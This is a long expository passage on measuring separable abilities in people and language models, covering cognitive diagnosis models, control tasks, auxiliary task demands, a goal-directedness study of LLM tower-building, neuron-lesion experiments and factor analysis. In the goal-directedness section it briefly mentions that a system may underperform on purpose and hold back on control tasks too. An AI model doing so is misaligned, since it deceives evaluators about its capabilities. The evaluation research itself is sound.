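Teachers have a similar problem when working out which skills a pupil is missing. Mislevy (1996), in *Evidence and Inference in Educational Assessment*, describes it as reasoning in two directions, from skills to the answers they make likely and from answers back to skills. In one of his examples, a pupil writes 824 − 157 = 747. The pupil borrows correctly for the ones column, but the tens column also needs borrowing, and there the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger instead.

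*Cognitive diagnosis models* simplify the problem by treating each ability as a skill that a person either has or lacks. They start from a *Q-matrix*, a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the item needs the skill. Here is one for three kinds of item in the arena:

| Item | Navigation | Object permanence |
|---|---|---|
| A: visible reward, difficult route | 1 | 0 |
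| B: hidden reward, one step away | 0 | 1 |
| C: hidden reward, difficult route | 1 | 1 |

The best-known conjunctive model of this type is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy output 'and' gate". It gives each item two numbers. The *slip* parameter, *s*, is the chance that someone with all the required skills still fails, and the *guess* parameter, *g*, is the chance that someone who lacks at least one of them still succeeds:

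$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{with every required skill}\\ g & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Someone who lacks one required skill therefore does no better than someone who lacks five.

Suppose that slip is 0.1 and guess is 0.2 on every item, and that all four combinations of the two skills are equally common. An agent with navigation only has a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 chance of passing A and failing B and C. The chances for the other three profiles are 0.128 (neither skill), 0.016 (object permanence only) and 0.009 (both). Dividing each of the four chances by their sum gives the probability of each profile after this result. The table shows these probabilities next to two other cases.

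| Skills | Took only C, failed | Passed A, failed B and C | Passed A and C, failed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32% | 18% | 12% |
| Navigation only | 32% | 79% | 55% |
| Object permanence only | 32% | 2% | 2% |
| Both | 4% | 1% | 31% |

Knowing only that the agent failed C makes it unlikely that the agent has both skills, but leaves the other three profiles equally probable. Adding the results on A and B mostly identifies the profile. In the last column, the results on B and C conflict, so the probabilities depend on how likely a lucky guess on C is compared with a slip on B.

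### When the answers determine the skills

This calculation took the slip rates, guess rates and profile frequencies as known, but the analyst usually has to estimate them from the same answers. *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (2011) shows by counting that one single-skill item per skill is too few for this. With two skills, the two items have four possible patterns of results, whose frequencies provide three independent numbers, but there are seven unknowns: two slip rates, two guess rates and three profile frequencies.

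Several papers together established the full conditions for DINA to be identifiable. Chiu, Douglas and Li (2009), in *Cluster Analysis for Cognitive Diagnosis*, introduced the *complete* Q-matrix, which can distinguish every skill profile. For DINA, a Q-matrix is complete if each skill has an item that tests it alone. Xu and Zhang (2016), in *Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models*, proved that each skill must also be required by at least three items. A test can meet both conditions and still not be identifiable. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, added that once one single-skill item per skill is set aside, no two skills may be required by exactly the same remaining items. The three conditions together are necessary and sufficient, assuming that every combination of skills occurs in the population and that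 people with all the skills an item requires are always more likely to answer it correctly than people without them.

The three items A, B and C are not enough because each skill appears in only two of them. Five items are enough if two are of type A, two of type B and one of type C. One A, one B and eight Cs are not enough, even though each skill appears in nine items, because all eight Cs need both skills. Gu and Xu simulated this ten-item test with 100,000 test-takers and a true guess parameter of 0.2 on every item. One best-fitting solution had guess parameters of 0.199 and 0.201 for the two single-skill items. Another had 0.321 and 0.046, with slightly different profile frequencies, but it fitted the answers exactly as well, and a larger sample would not help to choose between them.

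Leaving out the single-skill items causes a different problem. If a test contains only A and C, an agent with neither skill and an agent with object permanence alone should each fail both items, however many copies of each they take. This is the 0/0 case again. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) groups the profiles that such a test cannot separate and estimates the share of the population for which the test can determine each skill. Here, the test can determine object permanence only for agents that can navigate.

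Some violations matter less than others. Gu proves in *Generic Identifiability of the DINA Model and Blessing of Latent Dependence* that some profile frequencies always remain undetermined if a skill has no single-skill item or if only one item requires it. Two items can be enough for a skill if the rest of the test is sound and having that skill is statistically related to having the others. This relationship, positive or negative, supplies some of the information that a third item would have given.

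These results all concern the slips, the guesses and the frequencies of profiles in the population. With a fixed number of items, adding test-takers can make those estimates as precise as one likes, but each test-taker's profile stays uncertain. In the earlier example, the probability that an agent has only navigation is 79 percent if it passes A and fails B and C. If it takes the five-item test, passes both A items and fails the rest, the probability rises to 95 percent.

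### Wrong Q-matrices and inseparable skills

The analysis so far assumes that the Q-matrix is correct. Suppose that item A also needs object permanence, perhaps because the reward briefly disappears behind a ramp, but the Q-matrix lists only navigation. If half of the agents that can navigate also have object permanence, agents that can navigate will pass A 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55 percent of the time. The analyst would then estimate a slip of 0.45, when the true figure is 0.1. A high slip estimate is therefore a reason to check whether the Q-matrix omits a skill.

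The answers can also help correct the table. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) gives conditions under which the data determine the Q-matrix along with the model's other parameters. For eight skills, these conditions require at least 12 items. Even then, a column shows only which items need the same skill, and someone still has to decide what that skill is.

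Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, applied this idea to the answers of 2,765 language models to 903 difficult mathematics problems. They grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their texts and solutions, and treated each entry in the resulting Q-matrix as 90 percent likely to be correct. Then they fitted DINA, using the answers to revise the entries. One problem was to find the smallest distance between the origin and a parabola. It was first classified under "range of functions" based on its text, and the revision added "solve equations", which the solution requires. Another problem was first classified under complex numbers because the equation *r*³ = 1 appears in its solution. The revision replaced that skill with equation solving and the range of functions.

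These corrections look sensible, but the fitted model's average slip parameter is about 0.5, which means that a tested model credited with every skill a problem needs still gets it wrong about half the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems. That is probably part of the explanation, but such a high slip rate also means that the listed skills leave out much of what makes these problems hard. The table may be missing skills, or treating each skill as either present or absent may be too crude for a skill such as solving equations, which can be easy in one problem and very hard in another.

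No correction is possible when two skills always appear together, either in the items or in the agents. If every item that needs navigation also needs object permanence, the test can only show whether an agent has both. If every agent has both skills or neither, A, B and C divide the agents in the same way, and the answers cannot show which item needs which skill. Gu and Xu's theorem excludes this case by assuming that all combinations of skills occur among the agents.

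With real benchmarks, the problem usually lies in the test items. Prunty and colleagues found that difficult questions tend to require many capabilities at once, and merged 16 capabilities into eight groups, putting together those whose demands rose and fell together. They point out that the capabilities in a group may still be distinct. The merged score cannot be used to tell which of them a system lacks.

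### Skill profiles of language models

In *SkillEval*, the largest of these studies, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,811 language models on 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. They had GPT-4o-mini list the skills that each question needs and merged its 13,276 different labels into 100 skills. A neural network estimated each language model's level on each skill. The network could learn any way of combining the skills a question needs, provided that a higher level on a skill never lowered the chance of success.

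The Q-matrix made the profiles reproducible. When Arda and colleagues retrained the system from different random starting points, the estimates for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. For IRTNet, a multidimensional model without a Q-matrix, the correlation was about 0, and it was only 0.10 to 0.43 even after one run's abilities were rotated to match another's as closely as possible. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the skills are the right ones, because every run used the same Q-matrix and a wrong Q-matrix could give equally stable results.

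Two other checks are more informative. Three annotators reviewed 780 question-skill pairs and accepted 83.6 percent of them by majority vote. They judged only whether each listed skill was necessary, so the figure does not cover skills missing from the list. A model's estimated level on a skill had a correlation of 0.73 with its accuracy on new questions needing that skill.

Restricting each question to its listed skills made predictions somewhat worse. Arda and colleagues measured prediction quality as the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. On new questions, SkillEval reached 72 percent and IRTNet 75. But this measure is a weak test of the profiles. In a separate test on 200 models that the network had not seen, predictions scored 68 percent when every model was given the same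 average profile, and only 69 percent when thousands of each model's own answers were used. Most of the predictive power came from knowing which questions are hard. The profiles mattered more for predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark, where the average error fell from 9.5 percentage points with no answers from the model to 6.1 with 20 well-chosen answers and 4.2 with all 7,618.

Estimating an ability reliably also requires enough questions. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 language models and got unreliable results for abilities with fewer than ten questions. For the 19 abilities with enough questions in all three of their benchmarks, they compared the estimates from one benchmark with those from another. For 14 of the 19, the correlation was above 0.5 in every comparison. Comparing benchmarks is a harder test than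 retraining on the same answers, since the questions are different, but it does not show that the abilities are distinct, because models that are better at everything would produce such correlations too.

### Testing the rule itself

The rules make different predictions about an item that involves two skills. Under DINA, people who lack one or both skills should all do equally badly. Under a *disjunctive* rule, where either skill is enough, everyone with at least one should do equally well. Under the product rule, having a skill multiplies the probability of success by the same factor whether or not the person has the other skill. Under the compensatory rule, having a skill multiplies the odds, rather than the probability, by a constant factor.

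Arda and colleagues report success rates that allow this comparison for two questions. One is about people trading books and requires tracking the order of events and who has which book.

| Estimated skills | Book-trading question | Word-count and Urdu question |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% | 93% |
| First only (order of events; word count) | 33% | 97% |
| Second only (who has what; Urdu dialogue) | 22% | 42% |
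| Neither | 10% | 12% |

Arda and colleagues call the book-trading question conjunctive. DINA fits it poorly because it predicts the same success rate for every model missing at least one skill, but the actual rates are 33 and 22 percent for models with only one skill and 10 percent for models with neither. Models with both skills succeed 74 percent of the time. The compensatory rule predicts 56 percent for these models, while the product rule predicts 0.33 × 0.22/0.10, or 73 percent.

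They describe the other question as one where either skill is enough, but the numbers support this only for the word-count skill. Models with only the Urdu skill succeed 42 percent of the time, and adding the Urdu skill to the word-count skill brings no improvement. Perhaps the question just needs the word-count skill, and models with the Urdu skill tend to be better in some other way.

The same doubt applies to the book-trading question. Models with both skills are probably stronger in general, so some of their advantage may come from abilities not in the table. A good fit on one question is also weak evidence for a general rule, especially since the researchers picked that question as an illustration.

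Keeping the agent the same and varying the demands is safer. In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 90 percent of trials when both navigation and memory are easy, in 60 percent when only navigation is hard, and in 45 percent when only memory is hard. If both are hard, the compensatory rule predicts 12 percent, the product rule 30 percent, and the weakest-ability rule 45 percent. A few hundred trials in each condition would distinguish the three predictions. However, a result near 12 percent could also come from a conjunctive task in which the two demands interfere with each other.

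## Designing tests that separate one ability from another

By choosing which tasks to compare, experimenters can largely separate abilities before they fit any statistical model. A *control task* removes the demand of interest and keeps everything else the same. One control for the hidden-reward task keeps the same ramps but makes the reward visible. Success on this control rules out poor navigation as the reason for missing the hidden reward, but not a lack of object permanence or memory, because hiding the reward adds both demands. A second control could hide the reward behind a single wall, so that the agent has no location to remember, but an agent that simply wanders behind things would also succeed.

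In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) removed the memory demand from a test of spatial working memory by listing all the player's earlier moves. The player opens boxes one at a time to find a token. After each find, a new token appears in a box that has not held one yet, and the player loses points for reopening boxes that turned out to be empty. Without the list, a player has to remember earlier moves as well as use them to choose the next box. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 without the list and 0.98 with it, so forgetting accounted for most of the points they lost. The language models always had the list, and several still scored near zero on the hardest version with images.

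Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember, while the models struggle to use information they already have. But another of their comparisons suggests that GPT-5, at least, probably had more trouble reading the image. Its score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received a text description along with the image. The text added no information about the boxes, so GPT-5 could evidently use the information once it had read it correctly. The types of error don't reliably show which ability failed either. The researchers count naming a nonexistent box as a failure to read the display and reopening an empty box as a failure of working memory, but a model that misreads the picture may also reopen an empty box.

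With *systematic variation*, the tester changes one demand in steps and holds the others fixed. If an agent succeeds with two and three hiding places but fails with six, while the routes stay equally difficult, the drop shows roughly where its memory reaches its limit. Holding the other demands fixed can be hard. Six walls take up more room than two, so the routes may get longer. In the box test, the hard version has 12 boxes instead of 8 and hides two tokens at a time instead of one. Players did worse on the hard version, but the comparison cannot show which change was responsible.

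### The same knowledge in easier and harder formats

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required speech would miss this understanding. Developmental psychologists call such extra requirements *auxiliary task demands*, which are different from the difficulty of the skill being tested. For example, putting a sum into a story adds a reading demand, whereas using bigger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

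In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether auxiliary task demands hide the abilities of small models more than those of large ones. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A researcher can test the same knowledge either by reading the probabilities a model assigns to different continuations of a text or by asking the model a question.

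For grammar, Hu and Frank's easier format compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the harder format, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical. They tested the prediction of a passage's last word in the same two ways. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared the probabilities of a few candidate answers in the easier format and had the model write the answer itself in the harder one.

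Models generally scored lower in the harder format, and the gap tended to narrow as models grew. The narrowing was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and analogies between digit patterns, but not for problems with a tempting wrong answer. One family of models, Pythia, mostly showed no narrowing. Hu and Frank also tested a single model on two of the tasks at different points in its training, and the easier formats revealed its abilities earlier.

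Whether a harder format hurts a small model more than a large one depends partly on the scale. In an invented example, the harder format lowers a small model's score from 70 to 50 percent and a large model's from 95 to 88. The small model loses more percentage points (20 against 7), but the large one loses slightly more in log-odds (0.95 against 0.85). Hu and Frank used log-odds for the tasks with right and wrong answers, so the narrowing they found is not just a result of the percentage scale compressing differences near the top.

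An easier format can also remove part of the ability the tester wants to measure. In one of the problems with a tempting answer, a chair and a coat together cost 13 dollars, and the chair costs 10 dollars more than the coat. Many people answer that the coat costs 3 dollars, but the correct price is 1.50. In the easier format, a model passed if it gave 1.50 a higher probability than 3. Small models slightly favoured the correct answers over the tempting ones on such problems, but they gave much higher probabilities to other, odd answers, so passing did not show that they could solve the problems.

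Hu and Frank tested models from 2024 or earlier, and later results on answer formats are less uniform. Haznitrama and colleagues gave newer models a text version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test that involves completing a grid of patterns. When the models had to write the answer instead of choosing among eight options, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56 to 38.5 percent and Grok 4 Fast from 69 to 55.5. GPT-5 rose from 54 to 60.5, although with 200 problems that rise could be chance.

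The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning for Claude and Grok on this test, which may explain part of the difference. In a separate comparison, switching it off improved multiple-choice scores, perhaps because a model that deliberates at length has more chances to be misled by wrong options. Having to read the list of options is itself an auxiliary demand, which Hu and Frank's models did not face because they never saw the candidate answers.

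### When adding a demand changes the other processes

All these comparisons subtract one result from another and attribute the difference to the demand that changed. This works only if the added demand leaves every other process unchanged, an assumption psychologists call *pure insertion*. The assumption fails in a simple building task from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025).

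The task takes place in a simulated world with three to five blocks of unknown height. A language model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10 percent. Averaging several readings reduces the error. For a block 9 cm high, the typical error is 0.9 cm for one reading and 0.3 cm for the average of nine. Every model took fewer readings per block when it needed the heights to build something than when estimating them was its only task. A tester who subtracted the score on one task from the score on the other would attribute the whole shortfall to building or planning, when part of it came from less careful measuring.

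Everitt and colleagues turned this problem into a method. They tested the component skills separately, predicted how well each model should do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compared the prediction with the actual result. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The researchers recorded each model's errors in the separate height-estimation task. A simulation then added randomly drawn errors of this size to the true heights of the blocks, picked the two that looked tallest, and recorded the true height of that tower. Averaging over 10,000 simulations gave the prediction. The score is

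$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{predicted result} - \text{random result}}$$

If random choice gives towers of 15 cm on average and the prediction based on a model's skills is 17 cm, a model that builds towers of 16 cm scores 0.5, because 16 is halfway between 15 and 17. A model with poor skills can still score 1, because the prediction takes them into account.

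The study covered eight models from 2024 and early 2025 and four composite tasks, including dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Most models performed worse than predicted, especially when they had to measure the blocks first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close to their predicted performance that the data could not rule out a full score. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the only task, but they did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

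Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as capability the models had but did not use. The transcripts suggest that the models did know how to combine the steps, since they nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building anyway.

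Performance might also decline because the conversation is long. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation at least as long as the original. Most did about as well as on the separate subtasks, with Gemini 1.5 Flash the main exception, so length is not the main explanation, at least for Gemini. But in this control, the researchers also told the models when to measure and that measuring was now the goal. In the full task, the models had to judge how much accuracy the tower needed, and that judgement may be another ability the subtasks don't test.

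One possible explanation, suggested by the measure's name, is a lack of motivation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed well below the prediction. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, as they would if each had a typical level of effort. Training could produce the same pattern, because developers may train models to keep their output short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The experiment shows that the models did not fully use a skill they had shown in another setting, but it does not show why. A system may also underperform on purpose. Control tasks alone cannot rule this out, because the system could hold back on them too.

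### Separate probes for knowledge and reasoning

Science tasks are too varied for a simulation of this kind. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) instead measured two abilities with separate questions and checked how well the scores predicted success on whole tasks. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B in eight areas, such as identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra or running a simulation of molten silicon dioxide. Each model worked inside a *scaffold*, a program that prompts the model, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. One of the two scaffolds had the model write its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, and the other used a structured format for the calls.

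For each area, experts wrote 20 to 106 multiple-choice questions about facts and 20 to 29 about reasoning. The researchers fitted a two-parameter item response model to each set to estimate every tested model's knowledge and reasoning levels in each area. They then used a second statistical model to predict task success from these levels, the area and its difficulty, and the scaffold. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation, area and difficulty for 30.1 percent, and the scaffold for 1.5 percent.

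The paper's abstract attributes the same 41.4 percent to the "base model", meaning the language model without its scaffold. With only three language models, the two descriptions are hard to tell apart. If Claude does best on the reasoning questions, as it usually did, any other advantage it has over the other models will look like an effect of reasoning. The second statistical model also has an adjustable baseline, knowledge effect and reasoning effect for each area and difficulty level. Three adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any three success rates, so the split between knowledge and reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that these effects are similar across areas.

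In molecular simulation, all three models got 19 of the 20 reasoning questions right, and their knowledge scores were 90, 90 and 95 percent. But on the more closely guided simulation tasks with structured tool calls, Claude succeeded 80 percent of the time, GPT-OSS 60 percent and GPT-4o 13 percent. The questions didn't reveal these differences, partly because they were too easy. Short questions also don't test whether a model can carry out a long procedure and recover from its own mistakes.

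Output format was a serious obstacle for GPT-OSS, whose responses contained formatting errors in 41 percent of runs, compared with 0.5 percent for Claude. When the task was to place a molecule on a crystal surface, GPT-OSS never succeeded with the scaffold that used a single text and always succeeded with the other, although its knowledge of surfaces was the same in both cases. The scaffold's small average effect hides this difference because the statistical model estimates one scaffold effect for all three language models, and Claude succeeded every time with either scaffold.

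In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started the models partway through each task by replaying steps from an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved the results when the task was to predict material properties with machine learning. Only a nearly complete run helped when the task was to identify molecules and ions or to plan chemical syntheses, so difficulty in getting started cannot be the main reason for failure in these areas.

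### What brain damage can show

Neuropsychologists separate abilities by comparing what different injuries leave intact. A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a *single dissociation*. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a patient, KT, who could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47 percent of irregular words, such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "mint". This might suggest that KT had lost a separate system for irregular words.

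But irregular words may simply be harder. Suppose both tasks depend on one ability, with difficulties of −2 and 1 on the Rasch scale, and an injury lowers a patient's ability from 3 to 1. Success falls from 99 to 95 percent on the easy task and from 88 to 50 percent on the hard one. The loss looks selective even though the injury affected only one ability, which both tasks use. Bullinaria's artificial neural networks behave similarly. Regular words reinforce one another during training, so the network learns them more thoroughly and loses them only after more damage.

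A second patient with the opposite pattern makes this explanation much less likely. WB could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Together, KT and WB form a *double dissociation*, and many researchers concluded that the brain has one system for known words and another for the rules of pronunciation.

Even a double dissociation can come from a single ability if one task is more sensitive to it than the other. Suppose two tasks both have difficulty 0, but their discriminations are 2 and 0.5. A patient whose ability level is 1 succeeds on 88 percent of the first task and 62 percent of the second, while a patient whose level is −1 succeeds on 12 and 38 percent. The first patient does better on the first task than on the second, and the second patient does the reverse, although they differ only in their level of one ability. A tester can detect this by comparing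 the two patients on each task, since the first patient does better on both. If more of the ability always helps, a single ability cannot make each patient better than the other at a different task. KT and WB pass this check because each does better than the other on one task.

A double dissociation shows that one ability is not enough to explain performance on both tasks, but not that the tasks use separate systems. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another with the opposite allergy. Both foods are digested by the same system, which has a few small components specific to each food. Differences in back-up strategies can also create a double dissociation. Healthy people use their legs and right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. Someone with an injured right hand can pick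 fruit with the left but cannot write on the blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit.

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) used a simulated reading network to challenge the inference from double dissociations to separate systems. Damage to one pathway mostly impaired reading of abstract words and damage to another mostly concrete ones, though random damage to either could produce either deficit. Bullinaria regards the disagreement as mainly about terminology, since this network had distinct pathways. He argues that a network without such divisions produces only single dissociations once the items are properly matched. Without matching, general damage to a single network can produce a convincing double dissociation, because a common irregular word can be easier than a rare regular one.

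### Disabling parts of a language model

With a language model, researchers can choose the injury, repeat it and undo it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the researchers calculated

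$$\text{importance} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times \text{sensitivity}$$

where *z* is the neuron's activity on each version and the sensitivity is how strongly a small change in that activity affects the model's preference for the correct answer. They selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task and disrupted them while the model did a different task.

They disrupted the neurons by replacing their activity with what it would have been on the other version of the problem. Setting the activity to zero is simpler but riskier. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed parts of five smaller models and found language deficits largely unlike those of human patients. They warn that such damage can create internal states that never occurred in training. The resulting failures may reveal little about what the damaged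 part normally does.

The table shows the average loss of accuracy that Han and colleagues found, in percentage points.

| Neurons selected from | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Unequal difficulty is unlikely to explain the selective losses, because average accuracy before the damage was between 81 and 85 percent in every domain and the losses occurred in both directions. Comparing losses is harder when the two abilities are scored in different ways. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which compares damage to comprehension and production in language models, withdraws one of its measures because the data do not determine that measure's scale.

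Shared vocabulary could also make tasks in the same domain depend on the same neurons. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of social and physical words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language tasks depended on different neurons from the other tasks, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separated from one another. This suggests that the divisions in the larger models are related to solving the problems. Shared formats may still contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template.

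Chater's objection applies here. A neuron that contributes equally to both versions of a problem has an importance of zero, even if the model needs it. The method therefore finds neurons that contribute differently to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 but misses those that contribute equally to both, which could include neurons used in all four domains. The experiment is good evidence that the domains depend on some different neurons, but it cannot show how much they share.

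## Finding abilities from correlations across many test-takers

Analysts use factor analysis to look for abilities in the differences between test-takers. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two tests may draw on a common ability, which analysts can try to estimate from the correlations alone. The British psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea in 1904, after noticing that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in seemingly unrelated ones. He proposed that a single *general intelligence*, or *g*, explained all the correlations. Psychologists have since found positive correlations, a pattern called the *positive manifold*, in most sets of mental tests. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores.

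### The factor model

A *factor* is a latent variable that the analyst extracts from correlations between tests. A test's *loading* is the strength with which its scores depend on the factor. With one factor, the model is

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + \varepsilon_i$$

where *x*ᵢ is a test-taker's score on test *i*, *f* is the test-taker's level on the factor, λᵢ is the test's loading, and the residual εᵢ is everything in the score that the factor does not explain. If the scores and the factor all have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the residuals of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

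$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j$$

Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. An analyst who sees only the correlations can work backwards:

$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56}} = 0.9$$

The other two loadings are 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 and 0.63/0.9 = 0.7. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains. The first test has a loading of 0.9, so the factor explains 81 percent of its variance and the remaining 19 percent is residual.

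With three tests there are three correlations and three loadings, so this calculation nearly always has a solution and cannot show that the one-factor model is wrong. A fourth test makes a check possible. If its loading is 0.6, its correlations with the others should be 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42, and there are three ways to split the four tests into pairs and multiply the two correlations. All three products should be equal:

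$$r_{12}r_{34} = r_{13}r_{24} = r_{14}r_{23} = 0.30$$

If the correlation between the third and fourth tests were 0.60 instead of 0.42, the first product would be 0.43. The analyst would then know that these two tests share something the other two lack.

With several tests and factors, the model and the covariances it implies are

$$x = \Lambda f + \varepsilon, \qquad \Sigma = \Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

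Here Λ is a table of loadings with a row for each test and a column for each factor, Φ holds the correlations between the factors, and Ψ holds the variances of the residuals. A computer searches for the values that bring the predicted covariances, Σ, closest to the observed ones. The model adds the factors' contributions to each score, so it is compensatory. It can only approximate scores on a task that needs every one of several abilities.

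### What the method does with entangled tasks

Suppose one memory test uses written words, another uses faces and a third uses melodies. Each score depends on memory and on a second ability, either reading, face perception or musical hearing. If these three abilities are unrelated to one another and to memory, only memory makes the scores correlate. The factor represents what the tests share, and the residuals contain the effects of reading, face perception and musical hearing, along with random error.

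As with a plain average, an unwanted ability that all the tests require stays in the factor. Suppose all three tests present their material as text, and every score is 0.6 times memory plus 0.5 times reading plus a residual, with memory and reading unrelated. The correlation between any two tests is then 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. A single factor with loadings of 0.78 fits these correlations perfectly, but its correlation is only 0.77 with memory and is 0.64 with reading. An analyst who named it "memory" would see no sign of a problem, even with more test-takers or more text-based memory tests. Adding reading tests that require hardly any memory would help, because a second factor could then account for reading. To avoid the problem, Miyake and Friedman (2012), in *The Nature and Organization of Individual Differences in Executive Functions*, use tasks that differ on the surface but still depend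 on the target function.

### Three executive functions in 137 students

Miyake and colleagues used this approach in 2000 because tests of executive function also measure other abilities. They gave 137 college students nine fairly simple tasks, three for each of three functions. One task for *shifting*, or switching between tasks, had students add 3 to a list of numbers, then subtract 3, then alternate between the two, and measured how much longer alternating took. One *updating* task had students remember the latest word they had seen in each of several categories. The *inhibition* tasks included the Stroop test and one in which students had to resist looking at a flash on the screen.

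The study used *confirmatory* factor analysis, in which the analyst decides beforehand which tests depend on which factors and then checks whether the resulting model fits. Each task could load only on its intended function, whereas *exploratory* factor analysis lets every test load on every factor. Nine tasks provide 45 variances and covariances, and the model had 21 adjustable numbers (nine loadings, nine residual variances and three correlations between functions), which left 24 degrees of freedom for testing its fit.

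No two tasks had a correlation above 0.34, but the functions they measure can correlate more strongly than the tasks do. Under the model, the correlation between tasks for two different functions is the product of both loadings and the correlation between the functions. If the loadings are 0.5 and the functions correlate at 0.6, the tasks correlate at only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. After allowing for this, Miyake and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 between the functions.

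They compared models using χ², which measures the mismatch between predicted and observed covariances. χ² was 20.3 for the model with three related functions, 36.2 for the model with a single function and 47.0 for the model with three unrelated functions, so both alternatives fit clearly worse. The evidence for separating updating from inhibition was much weaker. Treating them as the same function raised χ² by 4.0, just above the 3.84 needed for statistical significance, and the interval for their correlation ran from 0.30 to 0.96.

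The factors also helped show what the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures. Students with better shifting ability were less likely to keep using an old sorting rule, and adding inhibition to the model did not significantly improve the prediction. But the coefficient for shifting was 0.38, so shifting explained only about 14 percent of the variation in these errors. The test draws on shifting, but a low score is poor evidence that someone lacks it.

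### Later tests of the three-function model

According to *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*, many cognitive scientists adopted the three functions as a "gold standard". Later studies have given mixed support. In a 2018 review also titled *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues found that studies of different age groups had supported inconsistent models, from a single factor to more complicated structures. One of these is a *bifactor* model, in which every test loads on a common factor and some also load on a narrower one. Friedman and Miyake themselves moved to a bifactor model with separate factors for shifting and updating. It has no factor for inhibition because inhibition turned out to be almost indistinguishable from the common factor.

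Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues (2026), in *Miyake Revisited*, tested 247 young adults on a similar set of nine tasks and concluded that a model with three related functions fitted best. Their figures support this only weakly. Allowing three functions instead of one lowered χ² by 5.4, from 40.1 to 34.7, but with three extra parameters the fall would have to be about 7.8 to be significant. So the comparison that ruled out a single factor in 2000 does not rule one out here. The bifactor model had better fit statistics, but one of its loadings was 14.7, which is impossible because a factor can explain at most all of a test's variance.

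Noise was part of the trouble. In the new study, the Stroop task had a *reliability* of 0.20, meaning only about a fifth of the variation in its scores was consistent and the rest random. The flash task's reliability was 0.81. Even if the two tasks measured exactly the same ability, their correlation could be no higher than √(0.20 × 0.81), or 0.40. The observed correlation was 0.10.

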